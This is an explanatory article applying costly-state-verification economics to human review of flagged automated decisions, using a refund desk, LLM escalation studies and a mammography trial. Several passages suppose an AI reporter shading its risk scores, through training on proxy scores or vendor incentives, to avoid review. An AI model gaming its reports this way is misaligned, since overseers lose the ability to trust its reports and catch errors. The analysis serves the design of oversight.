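# Costly state verification and human review of flagged automated decisions

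## What it means to review automated decisions by exception

In review by exception, an automated system settles most cases and a person examines only those that meet a stated condition. For example, a customer might ask an online shop for a refund because a 60-dollar kettle arrived cracked. A program built on a large language model (software trained to read and write text) checks the message, the photograph and the order history, then either pays or refuses. Of a thousand requests a day, it might pass eighty to a clerk, who opens the file and decides.

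OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the tasks that suit AI agents. It recommends handing over to a person when the agent has failed too often at the task or when the action is risky, such as "authorizing large refunds". AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that reviewing every decision leads to rubber-stamping, while reviewing none leaves the agent's autonomy unlimited. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) makes a similar point about fatigue. It recommends human attention just before changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where the action affects people other than the user.

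This advice is sensible, but the shop can't use it to work out whether eighty files a day is too many or too few. Economists have studied that kind of problem since the 1970s, with auditors instead of clerks, and their terms apply here too.

The shop is the *principal*, the party that bears the consequences of a wrong refund and can pay to have a decision checked. The program is the *reporter*, the better-informed party whose report determines whether a check takes place. The *state* is the fact that the reporter has and the shop can learn only by checking, here whether the shop owes the customer the money. The *report* is what the program passes on. It is often a number, such as a 4 percent risk that the decision is wrong, but it can also be the action requested, such as a refund of 300 dollars. A *threshold* determines which reports lead to a check. If the shop sets it at 10 percent, a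 report of 12 percent sends the case to the clerk. A report that sends a case to the clerk is a *flag*.

The *review cost*, c, is the cost of the clerk's time to review one file. If a file takes six minutes and an hour of the clerk's work costs 40 dollars, c is 4 dollars. The *error loss*, L, is the cost of a wrong decision that nobody corrects. It is 60 dollars for a kettle refund that was not due, and perhaps more for a refusal that drives away an honest customer. The *error probability*, q, is the chance that the automated decision in a given case is wrong. The *amount of oversight* is the share of decisions that a person reviews, which is 8 percent in this shop. It does not measure how many errors are caught, since a clerk could read eighty files a day and correct nothing.

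### The order of events

The models depend heavily on who knows what at which moment, so the sequence needs stating exactly.

1. The shop sets the rule: which reports lead to a review, and what will happen if a review turns up an error.
2. A request arrives, and the program learns the state, or as much of it as the file reveals.
3. The program reports.
4. The rule sends the case to the clerk or lets it through.
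5. If the clerk looks, the clerk confirms the decision or changes it. Otherwise it stands.
6. The loss from any remaining error falls on the shop, and any penalty falls on the reporter.

The shop makes its rule before any case exists and may regret it later, for instance on a busy day when the flagged files all seem to be in order. *Commitment* is the principal's ability to bind itself in advance to a checking rule that it would later prefer to drop. The timing of the fifth step also matters, because a checkpoint that comes after payment, as Shi and DiFranzo put it, "records consent too late". A late check could still support a penalty, but it could not stop the payment.

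*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on customer-service chats at Taobao, Alibaba's main Chinese marketplace, in August 2024. Alibaba gave its AI system only chats about standardised issues, which were less than a tenth of the total. A monitoring algorithm followed each conversation and flagged those at risk of failing, and a human worker then took over and finished the chat. Of the 11,069 chats that the AI system handled, the algorithm flagged 44.1 percent because the issue was beyond the system's abilities and 8.6 percent because the customer showed frustration or doubt. Workers stepped in before any flag in another 12.3 percent. The AI system finished the remaining 35.0 percent alone.

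If a takeover counts as a review, the amount of oversight was 65 percent on these chats, which Alibaba had chosen as suitable for automation. The case also fits the six steps only roughly. No report triggered the 12.3 percent, because the workers were monitoring the chats themselves. And a worker who takes over a conversation halfway is finishing the job rather than judging a decision the system has already made.

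### Townsend's model and its counterpart

The original model, from Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), has two parties. One has an uncertain income that nobody else can observe, and the other provides finance or insurance. Before the income is known, they agree on a contract that sets which incomes will lead to a check and how much will change hands at each income. Once the income arrives, the informed party announces whether there will be a check. A check uses resources and reveals the income exactly. Without one, the informed party pays the amount agreed for unchecked cases.

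Townsend wanted to explain why closely held firms take loans with fixed repayments and open their books only when they default, and why insurance policies leave small losses uncovered. *Costly state verification* has since become the name for a class of models in which the principal can learn the state only by paying for it.

| Townsend's model, read as a loan | Review of automated decisions | The refund desk |
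|---|---|---|
| Investor, who cannot see the income | Principal | The shop |
| Borrower, who can | Reporter | The program (or its vendor, or the customer) |
| Income | State | Whether the refund is due |
| Claim that income is too low to repay in full | Flag | "12 percent risk of error" |
| Audit and its cost | Human review, at cost c | Six minutes of the clerk's time |
| Set of incomes that lead to an audit | Reports beyond the threshold | Risk above 10 percent |
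| Repayment, which depends on what the audit finds | Final decision and any penalty | Refund paid or refused; consequences for the reporter |

Townsend's borrower calls for an audit when income is low, whereas the program flags a case when the reported risk is high. The borrower also pays for the audit, although Townsend notes that an insured person can pass such costs on to the insurer through the contract. The shop pays its own clerk from the start. Both of Townsend's parties consent to the contract, while a shop imposes its rule on a program. A vendor can turn down a contract, which is one reason it matters who the reporter is.

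### Who the reporter is

The AI system itself is the obvious candidate. Training can lead it to shade its reports even if it has no motive to do so. *Manipulation* here covers any shift of a report away from what the reporter knows, whether intended or produced by training. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that gives some weight to a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what the firm wants. Its example is code that appears to succeed without doing what the firm needs. If developers scored a refund program on the number of requests it closed without help, it could similarly drift towards reporting low risk figures.

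The program's vendor, or the in-house unit that runs it, has an ordinary commercial interest. Stripe, a payments company, reports that the software firm Intercom charged customers 99 cents per resolution for Fin, its customer-service agent. A resolution meant that the user had confirmed the answer or had asked for no further help, so a case that went on to a human would normally earn the vendor nothing. Stripe presents the price as matching the value that users receive, which is fair. The pricing also gives a vendor some reason to keep flags rare, though it is not evidence that Intercom did so.

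The affected person can also be the reporter. The customer knows better than anyone whether the kettle was cracked on arrival, so an appeal is a request for a check from the person who has the information. This makes it closer to Townsend's insured person filing a claim than anything the program does. But appeals come only from people who think a decision went against them, since nobody appeals against a refund they should not have had. People also need a way to appeal. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents on agent systems and found a clearly visible means of challenging a decision in only one, compared with clearly visible monitoring traces in 37. They stress that the count covers what developers and researchers have made public and does not show which controls exist internally.

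### Where the analogy strains

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes monitoring, combined with reward or punishment, as the usual remedy when an agent knows more than its principal. An investor can punish a borrower caught in a false claim by taking money, but a program has no money to lose, so the punishment needs a substitute when the agent is software.

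*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) considers a setting without payments between the principal and the participants. The principal chooses between a new policy and the status quo, and can learn what any participant knows at a cost. The principal can use a finding only to change the decision.

The model in *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) keeps a penalty but changes its form. After a bad audit signal, the principal demands evidence, confines the AI agent to a sandbox (a closed environment where its actions have no outside effect), retrains it or revokes its permissions. The model assumes that being restricted lowers the agent's payoff, and deterrence depends on this assumption. Taking away a program's power to pay refunds protects the shop whatever the program is like, but it deters bad reports only if training has made the program's behaviour respond to the prospect of losing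 that power.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* has no fine in its account of verification. The firm buys verification of intensity s, for example hidden tests, which make it harder for the agent to get credit for work that only looks successful. The weight on the proxy score then falls from its starting value ψ_base to

ψ(s) = ψ_base · e^(−s).

One unit of verification leaves about 37 percent of the original weight, and two units leave about 14 percent. These percentages follow from the choice to model the effect with an exponential curve, so they are not estimates. The mechanism is still plausible, and it changes what the agent pursues instead of threatening it with a loss. This problem doesn't arise when the reporter is a vendor, because the shop can withhold the vendor's fees or end its contract.

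Human reviewers are also fallible, whereas a check in Townsend's model reveals the income without error. He acknowledged that imperfect checks would call for a different analysis. Participants in the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) overlooked small but consequential errors in an agent's work. Reviewers may also limit their effort, and *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes that choice in its model of workers who check AI output.

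Even a perfect review of one decision cannot show whether the program reported its true estimate of the risk of error. In Townsend's model, the investor pays for an audit that reveals the income the borrower made a claim about. The clerk's review reveals whether the refund was due, but what the program reported was a 3 percent risk of being wrong. Finding an error does not show that the report was false, because a program that reports its true estimates is still wrong in about three of every hundred cases it reports at 3 percent. Nor does a correct decision show that the report was true, since a program that estimated the risk at 30 percent and reported 3 percent would still be right seven times in ten.

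Strictly speaking, the program's private information is its own estimate, which the clerk never sees. The shop can only test the stated figures in bulk, by checking whether they match observed frequencies, a property called *calibration*. Among 1,000 cases reported at 3 percent, about 30 errors would be normal, so 90 would be strong evidence against the reports. Even then the shop would not know which reports were off, so it would have poor grounds for penalizing any single one. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (Chen, Hu and Yang, 2022) avoids the problem by assuming that the principal can pay to verify the agent's private signal itself. A shop might come near this if the program logged its estimate before reporting and the shop had reason to trust the log.

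### Which cases, how often, and what then

A checking rule must specify which cases to check, how often to check them, and what happens after a bad finding. Townsend's notation separates these three parts. His basic contract specifies a set S of incomes that always trigger a check, and no other income ever does. In a later version, the informed party claims an income w′ when the true income is w. The contract then specifies the probability π(w′) of checking each claim and the payment d(w, w′) after a check, which depends on both the true income and the claim.

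The refund desk can select cases for review with the 10 percent threshold, or with a rule that sends every refund above 200 dollars to the clerk. OpenAI's two triggers also select cases. The shop decides separately how often to review. The clerk might read every flagged file or only half of them, and might also do a *random check*, opening each unflagged file with probability a. If the clerk finds a mistake, the shop can correct only the refund, or it can also withhold the vendor's fee, have the program retrained, or narrow what the program may do alone.

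How well a given chance of review deters false reports depends on the penalty. A one-in-two chance of review deters a vendor less if it stands to lose a 99-cent fee than if it stands to lose the contract. But frequency and penalties matter in this way only if the reporter can gain from a false report. When nobody has a reason to distort the program's scores, the shop only has to decide which files are worth 4 dollars of the clerk's time.

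## Setting the threshold when the system's scores can be trusted

A file is worth opening when the loss that a review prevents, on average, exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose that the program reports its honest estimate of q, that these estimates are calibrated, and that the clerk puts right every error in the files that reach the desk. If the shop lets a case through, it loses L with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is q times L. If it sends the case to the clerk, it pays c whatever the clerk finds. Review is the cheaper choice when

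qL > c, or equivalently q > c/L.

The threshold is the review cost, c, divided by the error loss, L. The program should act alone only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L. For the kettle refund, with c at 4 dollars and L at 60, the threshold is 6.7 percent, so the program's chance of being right must be at least 93.3 percent. The 10 percent threshold in the earlier example was too high for that desk, because a case at 8 percent risk carries an expected loss of 4.80 dollars, which is 80 cents more than the clerk's review costs.

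The threshold depends only on the cost of a review and the cost of a mistake, not on the program's overall accuracy. A more accurate program leaves fewer cases above 6.7 percent, so the clerk has fewer to review, but the threshold stays the same.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule is older than Townsend's model. C. K. Chow set it out in papers of 1957 and 1970 on automatic classifiers, programs that assign each item to a category. His classifiers could decline to decide, which the field calls the *reject option*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the loss is 1 for a wrong category and c(x) for a rejection, where c(x) can vary by item. The classifier rejects an item when the probability that its best guess is correct is at most 1 − c(x). Replacing c(x) with c/L gives the shop's rule.

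*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories and a rejection cost of 0.2. The classifier picks a category if its probability is above 0.8 and otherwise rejects the item, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The shop therefore needs accurate scores mainly for cases near the threshold. A program that reports 2 percent when the truth is 5 percent is still on the correct side of a 10 percent threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) overstates the requirement when it says that Chow's rule needs exact knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

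Later theory still builds on Chow. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) includes a proof that a newer method, which compares two probability distributions, can reproduce his rejections at any given cost. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) connect their work to two other approaches that build on Chow's. In *selective prediction*, a model answers only the cases where it is confident enough, and its designer trades the share of cases answered against the error rate on them. In *learning to defer*, a model can route a case to a human expert, and the choice depends partly on the expert's accuracy. The model might therefore keep a doubtful case because the expert would do no better. This can't happen at the refund desk, where we assume the clerk is always right.

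*Removable Defects* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Cortes and colleagues that if a system can learn only a restricted range of rules, the best set of cases to reject need not be the set where the system's own confidence is low. A separate detector then has to select the cases, and the threshold applies to its confidence instead. *Removable Defects* argues that detection takes few resources, because the resources needed grow only with the logarithm of 1 over the miss rate. But that bound comes from a setting where the detector can keep drawing fresh evidence, and a refund file contains a limited amount.

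### The refund desk with graded risk

A larger shop might receive 10,000 requests a day, with each review costing 5 dollars and each uncorrected error costing 50. If the requests' error probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 20 percent, the average is 10 percent, so without any checks the program would make about 1,000 wrong decisions a day.

The threshold is 5/50, or 0.10, and half the requests lie above it. Reviewing that half costs 2.50 dollars per request when spread over all 10,000. The other half goes through with an average risk of 5 percent, for an expected loss of 2.50 dollars each, or 1.25 dollars when spread over all requests. The total is 3.75 dollars per request. Reviewing everything would cost 5 dollars per request, and so would reviewing nothing, since the average risk is 10 percent.

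The selective rule therefore saves 12,500 dollars a day compared with reviewing every decision or reviewing none. It also lets through about 250 errors a day. Catching those would take another 5,000 reviews, which would cost 25,000 dollars and prevent 12,500 dollars in losses.

For any review cost up to 10 dollars, the threshold is c/50 and the reviewed share is

(0.2 − c/50) / 0.2 = 1 − c/10.

Spending on review is c times that share, c(1 − c/10) per request. It rises until c reaches 5 dollars and then falls.

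| Review cost (dollars) | Threshold | Share reviewed | Review spending per request | Error losses per request | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 80% | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 50% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 20% | 1.60 | 3.20 | 4.80 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0% | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The peak falls at exactly 5 dollars only because the risks are evenly spread. But because spending on review rises and then falls as each review gets more expensive, a review budget is a poor measure of oversight. A shop that spends 1.60 dollars a request might be checking 80 percent of its decisions or 20 percent. And if better software cut the cost of a review from 8 dollars to 5, the review bill would go up by more than half, even though the shop would be better off overall. A manager who saw only the bill could easily mistake this for a failure.

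So far every mistake has cost the same, but real refunds differ in size, and the threshold should vary with them. With reviews at 5 dollars, a mistake that costs 200 dollars calls for a threshold of 2.5 percent, which sends 87.5 percent of such requests to the clerk. If a mistake costs 20 dollars, the threshold is 25 percent, and no request in this shop is that risky. Sending every refund above 200 dollars to the clerk is only a partial solution because it ignores the risk score, just as a single 10 percent cut-off ignores the amount. A better rule multiplies the risk score by the amount and sends the request to the clerk if the result exceeds 5 dollars. *Removable Defects* likewise calls a system "mis-built" if nobody can adjust its escalation threshold when the stakes change.

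### When there are not enough reviewers

Now suppose the clerks can handle only 3,000 files a day. The shop should give them the riskiest 30 percent of requests, which raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.14. The least risky file they review has a 14 percent chance of containing a 50-dollar mistake, so reviewing it is worth 7 dollars and costs 5. The limit raises the total cost from 3.75 to 3.95 dollars a request, which adds 2,000 dollars a day.

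The shop is acting as if a review cost 7 dollars, which is also the most it should pay for one more review, for example in overtime. An extra review is worth less as capacity grows, and its value falls to 5 dollars when the clerks can handle 5,000 files.

*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates a 1970 result of Chow's that gives the same answer without assuming an even spread of risks. On a plot of the remaining errors against the share of cases rejected, the slope at any point equals the threshold. At a threshold of 0.14, another 100 reviews would catch about 14 errors.

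*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a model by Pietraszek with such a limit, which minimises cost while keeping the rejected share below a given value. Under a limit, the right threshold also depends on the number of requests that day. With 12,000 requests, 3,000 reviews cover a quarter of them and the threshold rises to 0.15. With 6,000 requests, the limit no longer binds and the threshold drops back to 0.10. If a shop fixed the threshold at 0.14, it would flag more requests than its clerks could review on the first day and too few to keep them busy on the second.

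### Scores that are honest but wrong

A program can report exactly what it estimates and still be wrong in a consistent direction. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. An overconfident program decides cases it should have sent to a human reviewer, while an underconfident one sends the reviewer cases it could have decided itself.

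Suppose every reported risk at the refund desk is 4 percentage points too low. The shop still flags requests with a reported risk above 10 percent, but their true risk is now above 14 percent. The clerks receive 3,000 files and the cost is 3.95 dollars a request, the same as under the staffing limit, but now some clerks are idle. If the reported risks are 4 points too high, the clerks receive 7,000 files and the cost is again 3.95 dollars a request.

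In this example, a bias of μ adds 125μ² dollars to the cost of each request, so small biases add little. A bias of one percentage point adds about a cent, and 4 points add 20 cents. Ten points add 1.25 dollars, which cancels the entire gain from reviewing selectively. A constant bias also leaves the files in the right order of risk. Errors that overstate some risks and understate others can do more lasting damage, because they can disrupt that order and no change in the threshold restores it.

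### How eight language models decided when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured thresholds and biases in eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. They took their tasks from records of human decisions: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crd-workers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They used a fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a robustness check. The model made a yes-or-no prediction, then saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. Most conditions used 250 scenarios.

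Each scenario normally included an accuracy signal, a sentence giving the success rate of a simple statistical rule on cases of that kind. One signal was that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy, fitted a straight line, and read off the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. They call this the model's implicit threshold.

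The fitted line fell to one half at an accuracy of 53 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the smaller model had the lower value, at 56 percent compared with 81 percent for the larger one. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, the value was above 100 percent, so the line stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy.

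The models had no information about costs in these runs, so none of their thresholds was wrong in itself. But their spread matters to anyone who installs a model without measuring its threshold. At the 10,000-request desk, the correct threshold is 90 percent, and the program's chance of being right on any request is between 80 and 100 percent. If the thresholds were sharp cut-offs, a model with a threshold of 53 percent would flag nothing there, and one with a threshold above 100 percent would flag everything. In both cases the shop would pay 5 dollars a request. The real curves were noisier than a sharp cut-off, and some did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

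To estimate the models' confidence in their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal and found which stated accuracy had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 percent). Averages could hide larger errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80 percent, close to its actual 78 percent, but was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition.

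The method is indirect, since nobody asked the models for a probability. It assumes that a model responds to its own doubt in the same way as to a figure in the prompt, which may not hold. The finding that the errors differ by model and task seems safer to me than any single number would be—

the 66 percent included.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to change the models' thresholds by telling them that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75 percent the correct threshold. They counted how often each model made the cheaper choice.

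| Condition | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Signal and cost statement | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Signal, cost statement and more reasoning | 87.1% | 78.8% |

For Qwen, neither change did much without the other. Fine-tuning worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the same model on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, compute the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in almost every test, including every test on film ratings, which were not in its training data.

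These tests show whether a model acts sensibly on a reliable accuracy figure that someone else supplies, but not whether it can produce one. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal from the fine-tuned model's input, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Its score fell to about 84 percent overall, and to between 48 and 68 percent at the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact accuracy matters most. The hard part is getting a trustworthy q, since a shop that already had one could compare it with c/L in one line of ordinary code.

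### A risk score in breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden used a risk score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram. It randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Every examination was therefore read at least once, and review by exception applied only to the second reading.

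*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025) reports that 7.2 percent of examinations in the AI group scored 10. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in that group, 44.2 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

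Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both.

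Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers against 93. A gap of that size could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, just under the trial's preset limit of a 20 percent increase. This supports the claim that halving the reading work did not make screening much worse on this measure. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

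The trial also didn't test the threshold separately. Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk scores and could turn on marks over suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more. They found more cancers with fewer readings, so the scores and marks probably helped, but the design cannot separate their effects from that of the triage. Other trials don't isolate the threshold's effect either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with a Korean study of AI support for single readers and a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI. It advises against using the pooled result because the three studies addressed different questions.

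The scale's makers calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, and the cut-off at 10 did not come from a cost ratio. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues give enough detail on the first 39,996 women in the AI group to see what a cost ratio might have implied.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found | Readings |
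|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | One |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | One |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | Two |

The value of a second reading depends on the chance that it finds a cancer the first one missed. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 9 percent of the trial's usual detection rate. Suppose that a second reading adds 9 percent at every score, which nobody has shown, and that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume. Finding one extra cancer would then take about 3 hours of second readings at a score of 10, about 47 hours at scores of 8 and 9, and over 1,100 hours at scores of 1 to 7.

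On these rough figures, the case for dropping the second reading at low scores is strong. It is much less clear at scores of 8 and 9, because 47 hours per extra cancer is close to the figure for ordinary double reading across all women. A programme with plenty of radiologists might well read those examinations twice. Many countries have too few radiologists, and for them the cut-off at 10 makes more sense as a capacity limit. Hernström and colleagues said in 2025 that economic analyses of the trial were under way.

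### How a wrong threshold shows up in operating data

At the refund desk, the most useful figures come from files just above the cut-off. If the threshold is right, clerks should find errors in about 10 percent of them. A rate of 4 percent would mean that the shop was paying 5 dollars for reviews worth 2 dollars. A rate of 20 percent would suggest that some files below the cut-off were worth reviewing too. This assumes that clerks notice the errors in the files they review.

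The average over all reviewed files is less informative. With the right threshold, clerks in the example change 15 percent of the decisions they see and confirm the rest. It would be a mistake for a manager to treat those confirmations as wasted reviews and raise the threshold.

It is also useful to track the share of cases flagged, because a change in that share under the same rule means that either the cases or the scores have changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography program on past examinations. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1 percent of screen-detected cancers, and the newer version did so for 93.5 percent. A hospital that installed the update and kept its cut-off at 10 would therefore no longer flag the same set of cases.

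Errors below the cut-off are harder to see, and some surface late. MASAI's organisers had to wait two years to count interval cancers. In the meantime, they checked that the share of women recalled for further tests did not fall below its pre-trial level, and they could have stopped the trial if detection had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Sánchez describes a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose weakness went unnoticed in routine use. An outside evaluation put its ability to rank patients by risk at 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was too poor for a different threshold to fix.

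An error discovered later does not always mean that the threshold was too high. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports on 46 interval cancers whose screening images radiologists reviewed again, knowing the diagnosis. Nineteen of the cancers had received low risk scores, and in 12 of those the radiologists found no sign of cancer. A second reading would probably have missed those 12 too.

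Consistent bias is easier to correct. The refund desk receives about 500 requests a day with a reported risk between 10 and 11 percent, and the clerks should find about 52 errors among them. If they find 72, the reports are probably about 4 points too low, and the shop can compensate by flagging everything reported above 6 percent. This works because an honest program's scores don't change with the cut-off. A reporter that gains from avoiding review might start reporting 5 percent.

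## Why an interested reporter is checked only in one range of reports

A vendor whose program reports 5 percent to stay under a 6 percent cut-off is responding to the shop's rule. The shop therefore has to work out what the program would report under each rule it might adopt, instead of treating the reports as given and picking the cheapest threshold. Townsend's 1979 model analyzes this problem for a borrower who knows their own income and a lender who doesn't. Under his assumptions, the lender should check only claims of low income and take the same payment from everyone else.

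### What the two parties can agree on

The lender's income is fixed. The borrower's income, y, will fall between α and β, and both parties know in advance how likely each value is. The borrower is risk-averse, so both can gain from a deal in which the borrower pays more when y is high and less when it is low. But without a check, only the borrower will see y.

A contract is a pair [g, S]. The function g(y) is the payment from borrower to lender at income y, and it can be negative. S is the set of checked incomes, also called the verification region. A borrower who calls for a check bears its cost and then pays the lender g(y) for the income y that the check reveals. A borrower who doesn't call for one can pay any amount the contract allows for some unchecked income, because the lender can't tell which of those incomes is the true one.

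Suppose the contract asks for 50 at an income of 100 and 40 at an income of 80, with no check at either. A borrower with 100 will simply pay 40. Townsend calls a contract consistent if the borrower has no reason to depart from it, and his Lemma 2.1 gives two conditions for this:

- the payment equals a single constant, C, at every income outside S;
- at every income inside S, the payment plus the cost of the check is less than C.

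The first condition holds because the borrower will always choose the smallest payment available without a check. The second holds because the borrower has to call for the check, and won't do so if paying C is cheaper. A borrower outside S gains nothing by calling for a check, because it would reveal the true income and the borrower would owe C plus the cost of the check.

Lemma 2.2 shows that the parties lose nothing by using only consistent contracts. Both can work out in advance what the borrower will do under any contract, so they can write a contract that specifies that outcome directly. For example, the contract for 50 and 40 was in effect a contract for 40 at both incomes.

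The flat payment is a response to hidden information, and it would usually be a poor way to share risk if both parties could see the income. Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, works out the best repayment for that case. Ignoring limits on what the borrower can pay, it should rise with income at the rate

I_B / (I_B + I_L),

where I_B and I_L measure how strongly the borrower and the lender dislike risk. If they dislike it equally, they should split each extra dollar of income. If only the borrower dislikes it, the lender should take the whole extra dollar and make up the whole of any shortfall. The payment would be flat only if the borrower didn't mind risk at all.

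### Why the checks fall on the lowest incomes

Townsend proves that S contains every income below some cut-off γ and none above it, which Lemma 2.1 does not establish. He gives two proofs because the argument depends on what he assumes about the cost of a check.

Proposition 3.1, which covers a verification cost that grows with the amount at stake, is easiest to read as insurance. The insured person always pays a premium C and gets back I(y) after a check. Verifying a tiny payout costs almost nothing, the cost rises at least in proportion to the payout, and the first dollar of payout costs less than a dollar to verify. That first dollar, after the cost of verifying it, is worth more to the insured person the poorer they are, while its cost to the insurer is the same at every income. The value and the cost are equal at an income of γ. Insurance is worth having only below γ, so the insured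 person makes a claim and is checked at those incomes and no others.

Proposition 3.2 covers a flat cost per check, which seems closer to a clerk's six minutes. It needs more assumptions: income can take any value in its range, the lender is risk-neutral (caring only about the average payment), and the lender can always afford what the contract requires. Townsend argues by rearranging the checks. Suppose income is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a contract checks incomes from 0.3 to 0.5. Now suppose it checks incomes from 0 to 0.2 instead. Checks are as frequent as before, so they cost the same, and the lender's average payment can stay the same too. But the borrower now gets relief in the worst years instead of middling ones, so what the borrower keeps varies less around the same average. A risk-averse borrower prefers that, so the first contract wasn't the best available.

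With a flat checking cost, the borrower keeps the same amount at every checked income. The amount kept generally drops abruptly just above γ, because relief has to be substantial to justify the cost of a check. A borrower just above γ can't avoid the drop by reporting a slightly lower income, since the check would reveal the true one.

### Debt with default and insurance with a deductible

The contract can be read as a loan, where C is the face value of a bond and a borrower with an income below γ defaults. It can also be read as insurance, where the loss is β − y and the insured person files a claim only if the loss exceeds the deductible, β − γ.

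Shares need more checking than bonds because a shareholder's payment depends on profits at every level. An outside shareholder therefore has to verify good results as well as bad ones. Townsend takes this as a reason closely held firms borrow from outsiders, but he concedes that his model can't explain why many companies have both debt and publicly held shares.

Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, derive the same form of contract in a different way. Their borrower and lender are both risk-neutral, so neither gains from smoothing the borrower's income. The borrower needs the lender's money to carry out a project, and the contract must secure repayment with as little checking as possible.

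Attar and Campioni set out the proof in *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts*. The payment must be constant whenever the lender does not check, for the reason Townsend gave. The lender should check only when income falls short of that constant payment, because checking a borrower who could pay in full wastes money. In default, the lender should take everything left after the cost of the check. These three rules define the *standard debt contract*.

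The last rule keeps the number of checks down. If the lender leaves something to a borrower in default, the lender has to make up the difference with a higher face value, and more borrowers will then fall short of it. In Villamil's version of the proof, the problem is to find the contract with the lowest expected spending on checks for a given average repayment. Attar and Campioni note that if the borrower is risk-averse, the lender should leave the borrower a constant positive amount in default, which agrees with Townsend's result for a flat cost.

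### A loan in numbers

Take a borrower whose income is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a lender who must recover 0.3 on average and pays k for each check. Both are risk-neutral. Under a standard debt contract with face value D, the borrower pays D in full with probability 1 − D. With probability D the borrower defaults, and the lender collects an income that averages D/2 and pays k for the check. The lender breaks even when

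D(1 − D) + D²/2 − kD = D(1 − k) − D²/2 = 0.3.

The smaller solution is the face value, D. It is also the share of loans the lender checks, because the chance of an income below D is D.

| Cost per check, k | Face value, and share checked | Average spending on checks | Borrower's average income after repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.044 | 0.156 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
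| 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.169 | 0.031 |

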